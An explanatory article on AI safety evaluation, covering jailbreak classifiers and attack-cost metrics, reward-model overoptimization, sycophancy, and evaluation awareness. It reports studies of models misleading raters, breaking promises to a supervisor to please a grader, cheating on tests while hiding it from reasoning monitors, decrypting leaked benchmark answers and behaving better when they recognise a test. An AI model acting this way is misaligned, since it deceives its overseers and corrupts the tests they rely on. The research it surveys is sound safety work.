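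The dispute was partly about how to measure a jailbreak, and no agreed scale existed. In July Anthropic published a draft scale, developed with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, that scores a jailbreak on four things: how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. If a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools, its initial score is zero regardless of the other three. A jailbreak that revealed the Log4Shell flaw in 2021, before anyone else knew of it, would therefore have been serious, but one that gave the same answer today would score zero. The scale is sensible, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because Amazon's finding would presumably score zero or close to it.

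Around the same time, a researcher also claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined the researcher's examples and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only public information.

### What changed between the tests

| | Topics | Possible attackers | Incentive and feedback | What counted as a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Four kinds of weapon | 183 active testers | Up to $15,000, with limited feedback | One jailbreak for all ten questions |
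| Public challenge | Chemical weapons | 339 entrants | Prizes from the third day, with an instant grader | One jailbreak for all eight questions |
| 2026 version | Four kinds of weapon | Paid testers, 1,736 hours | Rewards for successful attacks | More than five of eight questions |
| Fable 5 | Cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and model copying | Hundreds of millions of users | Whatever an attacker could gain | For the US government, apparently one narrow jailbreak |

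The last column matters most for comparing the results. Fable 5 had not failed by the standard Anthropic had used since 2025, because nobody had shown a universal jailbreak. The prototype would also have failed by the standard the government seems to have applied, since nine of its testers' reports contained substantial answers to more than six of the ten questions. The main change was in how much failure people would tolerate, but someone who saw "no universal jailbreak" in 2025 and a suspended model in 2026 might think the classifiers had become less effective.

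They had reason to tolerate less, because Fable 5 could do more damage than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and affect many more people's computers. The government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 in late June, reportedly over similar concerns.

The topic also changed, from weapons to software flaws, where harmful and harmless requests are harder to tell apart. Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block some requests that were probably harmless, with a larger safety margin than for any earlier model. The weapons tests could not have shown how well the classifiers would handle requests about software flaws.

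### Which early claims held up

The claim that has held up best is that the classifiers make universal jailbreaks much harder to find. Some exist, but they have been rare in every paid or public test since the prototype. This is consistent with Davies's account of expert testers taking longer to break some newer models, and with Fable 5's score of zero in FAR.AI's comparison. Testers found no universal jailbreak in the first test, but that was never likely to last, and Sharma and colleagues did not predict that it would.

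The early figures for added computing and refusals proved too pessimistic for classifiers covering weapons. Anthropic had reported 23.7 percent more computing and 0.38 percentage points more refusals, and within a year it had reduced these to about 1 percent and 0.05 percent. But this progress did not carry over when Anthropic extended the classifiers to more topics. Fable 5 switched to another model in up to 5 percent of sessions. Although sessions and single requests aren't directly comparable, the classifiers were clearly interrupting far more people than they had on Sonnet 4.5.

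Sharma and colleagues had also claimed that developers could adapt the classifiers quickly by rewriting the constitution and generating new training data. The new cyber classifier supports this because it was ready within three weeks of the government's order, though its 99 percent success rate applies only to the technique in Amazon's report.

A better example is the August update to the biology classifier for Fable 5, which had launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including ones about symptoms and lab results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution with advice from outside experts, spelled out the harmless uses and retrained the classifier. In its tests, the number of biology requests that Fable 5 handed to a weaker model fell by about 85 percent. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally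 caught dangerous requests, but did not publish attack success rates from before and after the change, so the size of any loss in security is unknown. Questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules still went to the weaker model, which left Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research.

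## Ratings and tests that become training targets

When Anthropic retrained its biology classifier, it published how much the metric it was trying to reduce had fallen, but no attack success rates. A developer that tries to improve one metric can easily do worse on another. The economist Charles Goodhart noticed this in monetary policy in 1975. The general version, Goodhart's law, is that a measure stops being reliable once people use it as a target.

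Training can optimize a machine learning model very heavily for a measure, making the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, even if it scored well for the wrong reason. In effect, training searches for weaknesses in a rating, much as an adaptive attacker does with a filter, though nobody intends this. Researchers usually first evaluate a training method before much of this search has happened, when a high rating is still a good sign of a good answer.

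### Forty raters in 2022

The best-known early evaluation of RLHF is *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI used a screening test to select about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers and ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same prompt. The researchers used these rankings to build a reward model, which predicts ratings, and then used it to train GPT-3.

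The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the original GPT-3 of the same size in 85 percent of comparisons. When the researchers put examples of good answers in GPT-3's prompt, the contractors still preferred InstructGPT in 71 percent. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to the GPT-3 model with 175 billion.

InstructGPT also made things up about half as often as GPT-3 (21 percent versus 41 percent) on tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text. It gave about a quarter fewer toxic answers when asked to be respectful, but did no better on two tests of social bias.

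OpenAI also asked contractors who had produced none of the training data to rate InstructGPT, to check that the model had not just learned the tastes of particular people. These contractors liked it about as much as the original group did. But OpenAI had hired both groups in similar ways, and most of the prompts were in English and came from its own customers. New raters also can't reveal a weakness that all raters share. If most people trust a confident answer more than a hesitant one, a new group will reward the same false confidence.

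### How quality rises and then falls

Studying what happens when a language model is trained harder against a reward model requires knowing the true quality of every answer, which is too expensive to get from people. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead treated one large reward model's scores as the truth. The researchers used this model to label comparisons between answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to stand in for an ordinary developer's reward model. They trained language models against the smaller reward models and tracked the scores from both the smaller models and the large one.

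The score from the small reward model kept rising. The "true" score rose with it at first, then levelled off and fell. For reinforcement learning, the change in true quality closely followed:

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here log is the natural logarithm, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The variable d measures how far training has moved the language model from where it started. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is:

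KL = average of log [probability of an answer now / probability of that answer at the start]

The average is over the trained model's answers. If each of those answers had become 1,000 times as likely as before, the KL divergence would be log 1,000, or about 6.9, and d would be about 2.6. An unchanged model has a d of zero.

Quality peaks where the slope of R is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d = e^(α/β − 1)

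It returns to its starting level when α − β log d = 0, which is at d = e^(α/β). With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at d = e (about 2.7) and returns to its starting level at d = e² (about 7.4).

| Distance d | KL divergence | Change in true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | +1.36 |
| 5 | 25 | +0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

A model at a distance of 1 and a model at a distance of 5 are about equally good, but more training would improve the first and damage the second. A developer can't determine from one measurement of quality which side of the peak their model is on. The reward model's score doesn't help either, since it is higher for the second model.

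A better reward model makes the peak higher and moves it further from the starting point. If β falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the best distance rises from 2.7 to about 4.5 and the greatest improvement from 1.36 to 1.79. Gao and colleagues found that larger reward models and more comparison data had this effect. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point is a common precaution, but in their experiments it worked like stopping training early and did not improve quality at any given distance.

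Later work supports the shape of the curve more than it supports any exact formula. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall in a similar experiment, both with the original labels and with a quarter of them deliberately made wrong. They greatly reduced the fall by training several reward models and trusting an answer less when the models disagreed about it. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) found that such groups of reward models reduce the problem but don't eliminate it, because the models share some of their errors.

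Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) showed theoretically in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that the outcome depends on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. If these are rare enough and unrelated to true quality, quality will keep improving as a developer loosens the penalty on distance from the original model. If they are common enough, the score can rise without limit while the model ends up no better than when it started. Gao's formula is therefore an unreliable guide to how much to train, especially when the raters are people, whose errors may be less regular than a reward model's.

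### Wrong answers that look right

Human raters sometimes approve a wrong answer because it is persuasive, an error that matters for safety. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing computer programs. Raters had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared these verdicts with the known answers.

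After RLHF, the evaluators approved more answers, but the models had not improved at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that the evaluators accepted as correct rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading task and 18.3 points on the programming task. On the reading task, the models had learned to invent or select evidence and to argue more consistently for wrong answers. On the programming task, they wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple checks evaluators tended to run, even when it was wrong.

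An evaluation based on approval would have recorded this as an improvement. The researchers had not asked the models to deceive anyone, and a method that can detect deliberately planted deception did not work well on these models. The experiment used small models and hurried evaluators, so the effect may not be the same size in current products, but most people who use a chatbot are probably hurried readers too.

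### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with a model it had released to the public. On 24 and 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made the model far too agreeable. The model praised bad ideas and endorsed angry or impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) explains that the update added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI thought the new signal had weakened the main one, which had been limiting flattery. The ratings were probably not the only cause, because OpenAI had made other changes at the same time, including to how the model used its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

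The usual tests had looked good, as had a trial in which a small number of users received the new model. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and chose to rely on the test and trial results. The user trial was the weakest of these checks because it measured the same kind of thing as the new training signal. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on thumbs-up will do well in a trial that measures whether people like it.

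An average rating can also hide harm to a small group of users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users, of whom as few as 2 percent were easy to manipulate. The models learned to identify and manipulate those users while behaving properly with everyone else. A developer that tested the models only on typical users would have missed the manipulation.

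OpenAI then began measuring flattery and training against it. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports a score of 0.145 for GPT-4o on a test of flattery and 0.052 for GPT-5's main model, where lower is better. Early measurements of real traffic showed that flattery fell by 69 percent among free users and 75 percent among paying ones. The traffic data is more convincing because a developer can game its own test without meaning to, and such a large fall in ordinary conversations is harder to attribute to that.

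### Changing the rater

Developers have tried several replacements for people who compare answers. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues used a language model instead. On summaries, human judges preferred the model trained on AI ratings to one without this training 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model trained on human ratings. On potentially harmful requests, the model trained on AI ratings gave harmless answers 88 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the one trained on human ratings. AI raters are cheap and fast, and developers can give them written principles to follow. But a model trained on their ratings can also learn to exploit their mistakes, and they may miss the same problems as the model they rate.

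Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed in 2023, drops the separate reward model. It trains the language model directly to make the preferred answer in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the starting model. This makes training simpler and more stable, but quality can still fall as training continues. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that DPO and two related methods followed the same rise and fall, and that Gao's formula fitted them well. Quality sometimes began to fall before training had gone through the data once.

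For mathematics and programming, developers can replace opinion with an automatic check of whether the answer matches a known solution or the program passes its tests. DeepSeek used such checks to train its R1 reasoning models and avoided learned reward models for that work because they tended to be exploited during large-scale training. A model can't pass an automatic check through flattery, but it can still cheat, for example by writing code that handles only the cases in the test.

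| Method | What it replaces | What it improves | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI raters | Human raters | Cost, speed, consistency | The model exploits the AI rater's errors |
| DPO | The reward model | Simplicity, stability | Too much training still lowers quality |
| Automatic checks | Opinions about answers | Flattery and persuasion | The model finds a way to pass without doing the task |

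### Models that side with the grader

Automatic checks have let developers use much more reinforcement learning than before. All this grading could teach a model to help its user or to seek a high score, and the two goals usually produce the same behavior because the score normally rewards helping. To tell them apart, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed about the grader, the automated process that scores their answers.

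They made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and training manuals. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were the other way round. The measure is the difference in behaviour:

grader gap = rate of a behaviour if the grader wants it and the other party does not − rate if the other party wants it and the grader does not

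A single copy would not have been enough. A model that believes the grader likes a certain style might adopt it because it infers that users like it too. Making the grader's preferences conflict with the users' rules out this explanation.

The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish.

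| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

The late version looks either very honest or very dishonest, depending on what it believes about its grader. If an evaluator had tested only the copy that expected the grader to reward honesty, the late version would have looked safer than the early one, at 9 percent compared with 24 percent. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a summary on OpenAI's blog, reports the same pattern in a second task, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports to a regulator.

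The method also passed some sensible checks. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether the researchers had trained a model to please the grader, the user or OpenAI's leadership. The gap was 86 points for a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that another team had trained to cheat on tests, compared with 33 for the original.

The o3 that people could use had safety training, so these results do not describe it. The upward trend also varied between tasks, and most of the tests concerned programming, where graders are most prominent in training. Still, Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because guessing what the grader will reward works in nearly every training task. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits spread during training. It similarly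 predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward.

This is awkward because more varied training is also the standard remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson. That remedy works if the wrong lesson eventually lowers the model's score, which doesn't happen when the model correctly predicts what every grader will reward.

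### A penalty on what the model writes

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check this reasoning for cheating, often using another model. Developers may be tempted to penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions a plan to cheat. In October 2026 Google reported the results of doing this by accident in a small training run, separate from any model it released, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also covered the model's written reasoning.

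According to figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with cheating became 61 percent less common in the model's reasoning, but features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26 percent more common. Among the cases where the model cheated, the share in which it didn't mention cheating rose from 11.2 percent at the start of training to 36.4 percent by the end.

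If those features are a fair guide to how often the model cheated, 100 cases at the start would have become 126 by the end. Silent cases would have risen from about 11 to 46, while open ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while cheating became more common and much harder to see.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grader, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give the case as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. OpenAI had reached the same conclusion in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025), where a model under this kind of pressure kept cheating but stopped mentioning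 it.

Not training on a model's written reasoning preserves it as evidence only if the model doesn't control what it writes there. According to Cheng, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning unusually well, better than any newer model, and nobody knew this when the model came out because no test for this ability existed yet.

### Tests that end up in the training data

Safety tests become less meaningful when developers train on them. Once a red team publishes its prompts, developers have good reason to use them as training examples of what to refuse. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta built the classifier's 13,997 training examples from prompts that Anthropic's red team had released. This is a good use of the data, but it makes the classifier's score on the same collection misleading.

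The error can be large even if only part of a test has leaked. A model might give harmful answers to 20 percent of new prompts but only 1 percent of those it saw in training. If it saw 80 of a test's 100 prompts, its measured rate of harmful answers would be 4.8 percent, about a quarter of its rate on new prompts. Adding more published prompts to the test would lower the measured rate further.

The clearest measurements of leakage come from school mathematics. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) compared models' scores on a popular public test with their scores on about 1,000 new problems written to match it. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, although the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. A drop of this size would matter more for a safety test, where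 a developer may be trying to show that a failure rate is below 1 percent.

Models with web access can also find a test's answers while they are taking it. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that answers to questions in BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information online, had leaked onto the web in papers, blog posts and code. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking, found the encrypted answers and decrypted them. A private set of new questions solves the problem of leaked answers, but it doesn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested.

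### When a model recognises the test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) showed that leading models could already tell test conversations from real ones fairly well. Given one of each, the best model would have rated the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. Chinese models began showing this awareness later, but *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that in a few months they went from almost never showing it to nearly the level of American models.

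A model's ability to recognise tests can make a safety trend look better than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 percent of situations it thinks are real and in 2 percent of those it thinks are tests. If it recognises 10 percent of tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour will be 18.2 percent. If its successor has the same two rates but recognises 80 percent of tests, the measured rate will be 5.6 percent. Measured misbehaviour would fall by more than two-thirds without any change in how the model treats users.

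Models' ability to recognise tests may already have inflated the results of one safety technique. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes training, developed with Apollo Research, that was meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or hiding information. In tests, the rate of these covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent for o4-mini. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that recognising a test made covert actions less likely. The roughly thirtyfold fall therefore combines real improvement with better behaviour under observation, in unknown proportions. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, accept that such awareness has already influenced alignment test results.

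A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that the effect has become stronger in at least one new model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a programming task with an obvious opportunity to cheat. Half the time, the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
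|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 almost never cheated on most of the author's other planted temptations, but it did exploit accidental flaws in the scoring of an ordinary programming task. The author spent only a couple of days on this and calls the results very tentative. They come from one line of text in one task, but they fit the idea that a model can learn to avoid traps that look like traps.

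### What OpenAI found in late 2026

AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), based on reporting by The Decoder, describes a warning from OpenAI in early December that newer models can often detect tests and may then give the answers they predict evaluators expect. OpenAI's research from a month earlier supports the concern, although the direction of the error was surprising.

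Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. The tests were long tasks in which an agent met a warning, a restriction or some other obstacle and had to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, so the tests made them look less safe than they were.

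The gap seems to depend on how the models interpreted the test, since it was largest for those that most often stated a wrong guess about its purpose. A model that treats the task as a test of persistence may push past a restriction that it would respect in ordinary work. Hsu and Arnesen checked this by changing the prompt. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but its success rate rose substantially when the prompt gave the correct purpose and fell when the prompt gave a wrong one.

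This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2. The line in that experiment told the model that the benchmark measured behaviour, a strong hint about what the evaluator wanted to see. Both results are to be expected from models that try to satisfy a grader. Such a model will look better than it is if it guesses the purpose of a safety test correctly, and worse if it guesses wrong. An evaluator who knows only that the model recognised the test can't tell whether to adjust the score up or down.

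### Hiding the test, or using real conversations

One countermeasure is to find patterns in the model's internal activity that are associated with suspecting a test, suppress them, and run the test again. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, suppressing a pattern linked to fake or suspicious content made the model mention tests much less often and misbehave more. The results moved back towards those of the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, so some of the apparent progress between the two had depended on the newer model noticing that it was being tested. The method is imperfect because the same pattern may also affect how the model reacts to suspicious requests from real users.

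Monitoring internal activity can also detect things a model doesn't say. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that such a monitor detected signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of the grader in about 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even when neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. Højmark and colleagues' own method avoids the problem by planting beliefs during training. When they stated the grader's preference in the prompt instead, some models treated it as a trap and chose the answer that looked better.

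Another approach is to test models on real conversations instead of invented ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which OpenAI published in June 2026, describes how the company takes recent conversations with an existing model, removes identifying details, and has the new model continue from the opening part. Because the prompts come from real users, the new model has few clues that it is being tested. The method also covers ordinary situations that evaluators would not think to invent, in roughly the proportions in which they occur.

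The simulation seems to keep models from noticing that they are being tested. According to a comment under the LessWrong version, models mentioned being tested less often in the simulation than in real use, at least when the simulation did not include tools. Real use contains oddities, such as a tool that fails or a file that changes unexpectedly, which models sometimes take as signs of a test. The simulation is weaker at predicting B(later), the benefit after wide adoption, because its conversations come from people who were using the old model. They show how the new model would treat those users, but give less evidence of how it would treat attackers who have not arrived yet.

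Outsiders can rarely use this method because developers keep conversations private. OpenAI acknowledges that the most informative evidence about its models often depends on data that only the developer has. Independent evaluators who want a test that models won't recognise therefore have to imitate real use without seeing much of it.

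## Designing an early evaluation that predicts later results

An evaluator can't measure B(later) before a technique has spread, but they can choose whom to test, how hard to attack, how to score the results and when to repeat the test. Each choice affects how far the first figure will be from the later one.

### Testing the organisations that will use the technique

Suppose three groups will eventually use a safeguard classifier. Large AI developers will account for 50 percent of its use, companies that build products on other firms' models for 30 percent, and people who run open-weight models for 20 percent. The classifier lowers the attack success rate by 60 points in the first group, 20 in the second and 5 in the third. The average benefit is:

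0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 37 points

An inventor who tests the classifier only at large developers will report 60, however many of them take part.

Stratified sampling avoids this error. The evaluator divides the expected users into groups, called strata, and samples each in proportion to its size. For an AI safeguard, the strata should reflect the type of developer, the kinds of harm, and whether people use the model through an app, through a programming interface or as a download. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) explains that the sample gives the right answer on average if the benefit is the same throughout each stratum, and that otherwise the error depends on how much the benefit varies within strata.

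The main difficulty is recruitment, because many organisations decline to take part. Olsen proposes an easier method that uses an existing survey of the population. The evaluator checks how common each relevant trait is, limits the share of participants with that trait to slightly above that level, and recruits anyone willing until a limit is reached. If 25 percent of likely users had a security team, a trial of 40 companies with a five-point margin would accept at most 12 that had one. Olsen's example trials are hypothetical, so they don't measure how much bias the limits remove.

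After a trial, the evaluator can reweight its results to match the expected users. This takes little extra work, but the resulting estimate may be imprecise. Suppose the trial covered 100 systems, of which 90 belonged to large developers, 8 to companies building on other firms' models and 2 to users of open-weight models. If benefits vary within each group with a standard deviation of 20 points, the reweighted average has a standard error of 3.7 points, compared with 2.0 for a trial of the same size whose mix matched the expected users. The unbalanced trial would need more than three times as many systems to be equally precise. If it had included no open-weight users, reweighting could not have estimated the benefit for them.

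Adoption is usually voluntary, so the evaluator also has to predict who will adopt. Degtiar and Finucane (2023), in *Estimating Causal Impacts of Scaling a Voluntary Policy Intervention*, developed a method for this while studying an American payment scheme for primary care practices. They weight each practice's estimated benefit by its probability of volunteering:

expected benefit = sum of (probability × benefit) / sum of probabilities

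Suppose the 50, 30 and 20 percent in the example are shares of the organisations that could use the classifier, and that 80, 50 and 20 percent of those groups, respectively, will adopt it. The average benefit among adopters is then 27.2/0.59, or about 46 points. The method also includes the uncertainty about who will volunteer in the final margin of error. Like any reweighting, it corrects only for measured traits, which is why adjusting for household differences did not fix the Opower forecasts.

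### Guarding against a different mix of users

The expected shares are forecasts, so they can be wrong. In Bouyamourn's method, the evaluator names a likely direction of error in advance, such as later schools being poorer than those in the trial. The evaluator then chooses test sites that minimize the largest plausible error in that direction.

In the classifier example, open-weight models might grow from 20 to 40 percent of use while large developers fall from 50 to 30 percent. The average benefit would then be 0.3 × 60 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.4 × 5, or 26 points. An evaluator could report an expected benefit of 37 points and a plausible low of 26, and put more effort into testing open-weight systems.

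Bouyamourn tested the method in simulations based on a Tennessee school experiment and a study of small loans in Morocco. When the later population differed in the expected direction, the method had smaller average errors than existing methods. It doesn't protect against shifts that nobody specified, and it assumes that benefits change gradually with the characteristics of a site. That assumption may not hold for AI safeguards, since a user who runs a model without its classifier loses the whole benefit at once.

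An evaluator who can test at only a few sites should choose typical ones. Gechter, Hirano and colleagues (2024), in *Selecting Experimental Sites for External Validity*, studied where to test a programme that helps migrant workers in South Asia send money home by phone. They used a model, based partly on an earlier experiment, to estimate how much a trial in one place would improve decisions about hundreds of other places.

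In a model of one programme, the most useful test sites were those that resembled many of the others. Testing where the programme was expected to work best, then assuming the same result elsewhere, led to worse decisions than running no new trial. A single randomly chosen site was almost useless, and each additional site helped less than the one before. Although these results cover only one programme, they are a good reason for a safety institute that can work with only three partners to avoid choosing the three most enthusiastic.

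### Seven assumptions behind a larger programme

Degtiar and Finucane list seven assumptions needed to extend a trial's result to a larger voluntary programme. The table restates them in plain terms and adds ways each could fail for an AI safeguard.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The evaluator has accounted for all relevant differences between users and non-users in the trial | Companies with better security staff choose the safeguard |
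| Every kind of user in the trial has a comparable non-user | All the large developers already use it |
| One participant's use does not affect another's results | Blocked attackers move to the comparison group |
| No unmeasured difference between trial users and later users changes the benefit | Later users face more determined attackers |
| Every kind of later user could have been in the trial | The trial excluded open-weight models |
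| The benefit and the way people run the technique stay the same as more users join | Attackers study the safeguard, and busy staff skip steps |
| The same traits lead organisations to volunteer later as during the trial | Early users wanted security, and later ones want to satisfy a regulator |

Randomly assigning the safeguard satisfies the first two assumptions. Better sampling makes the fourth, fifth and seventh more plausible. Neither can ensure that the benefit stays the same as adoption grows, and evidence from car theft, surgical checklists and brake lights suggests that it often doesn't. The evaluator therefore also has to test the technique against attackers who adapt to it, and repeat the test as the technique spreads.

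### Attackers with a stated budget

Using adaptive attackers reduces the error from testing only old attacks. Adaptive attacks are expensive because they need skilled people or a lot of computing, so the evaluator should state how much money, time and information the attackers had. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing attacks at the same budget or the same success rate. Most papers instead report a single result, usually the highest success rate the researchers could reach within their budget.

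*TRACE* (2026) gives a simple formula for the cost of a success:

cost per success = average spent per request / success rate

The table applies it to two invented defences, with cost measured in attempts.

| | Average attempts per request | Requests broken | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 2 | 80% | 2.5 |
| Defence A | 10 | 20% | 50 |
| Defence B | 100 | 20% | 500 |

The two defences have the same attack success rate, but each success costs ten times as much against B as against A. Compared with the undefended model, A raises the cost 20-fold and B 200-fold. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) instead proposes a score that gives less credit to successes that took more steps. That score is convenient for ranking attacks, but a cost in hours or dollars is easier to compare with what an attacker might gain.

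An evaluator should report the effort needed to find an attack separately from the effort needed to reuse it. A universal jailbreak may take weeks to find but seconds to copy, so an average of the two would be misleading.

If the attackers find nothing, the evaluator can still report a lower bound on the cost of breaking the system. Suppose 1,000 different attacks cost $10 each and all fail. The true success rate for attacks of that kind is probably below 0.3 percent, so finding one that works should cost at least $10/0.003 on average, or about $3,300. The evaluator spent $10,000 to establish that bound, about three times the bound itself, so showing that a system is expensive to break requires a large budget. FAR.AI similarly reports that the models it could not break would cost more than a stated sum to break.

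Testing in stages can reduce the number of trials needed. Timm and colleagues had 1,500 attacks and 360 harmful requests, so testing every combination would have taken 540,000 trials per model. They first tried each attack on 40 requests, eight per domain, which took 60,000 trials, and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. They probably lost few good attacks this way, since an attack with an independent 75 percent chance of success on each request would be dropped from a given domain only about 3 percent of the time.

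The baseline needs the same number of tries as the attack. If an attack gets five answers per request, Nguyen and colleagues recommend sending the plain request five times too. They also recommend counting calls to the target model separately from calls to the models that write and judge the attacks, because the two kinds of calls affect different attackers differently.

One version of an attack may also miss weaknesses that another version finds. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) found this in two families of attack and recommends reporting results for all the versions tested. If one version succeeds on 40 of 100 requests and another succeeds on 35, including 20 on which the first failed, an attacker who tries both can succeed on 60. A developer who knew only the best version's score might fix the 40 and leave the other 20.

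### Failures too rare to appear in a test

A model may handle a thousand test queries safely and then fail after release because it receives a hundred thousand. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to predict some of these failures. Instead of recording whether each query produced a harmful answer, they estimated the probability that it would, even if that probability was tiny. They then looked at how the highest probability grew with the number of queries n. It roughly followed:

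−log p(n) = C / n^k

C and k are constants that the evaluator estimates from the riskiest test queries. In the invented example below, the evaluator measures the first two rows and forecasts the others. The exponent shrinks by a third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Queries | Highest chance of a harmful answer | As a power of ten |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10^−6 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 10^−4 |
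| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 | 10^−2.67 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 | 10^−1.78 |

When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of a serious problem, but not to support a precise claim of safety.

The method forecasts risk for a larger number of queries than were tested. It assumes that later queries come from the same source as the test queries and that attackers do not adapt, so it cannot account for new kinds of user or attack. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applied it to toxic prompts from real chats and found that it underestimated the highest risk for all 11 models tested. One reason such forecasts fail is that real use can include rare kinds of prompt that are missing from the test.

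A related method predicts how often attacks succeed when the attacker keeps trying. *The Great Pretender* (2026) describes how researchers use 100 tries to estimate success after 1,000, by assuming that the chance of success varies between targets according to a beta distribution. If the chance averages 0.5 percent per try but is concentrated in a few weak targets, with beta parameters of 0.1 and 19.9, 200 tries would break about 21 percent of targets. Assuming identical targets would give an estimate of 63 percent.

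### Predictions with a date

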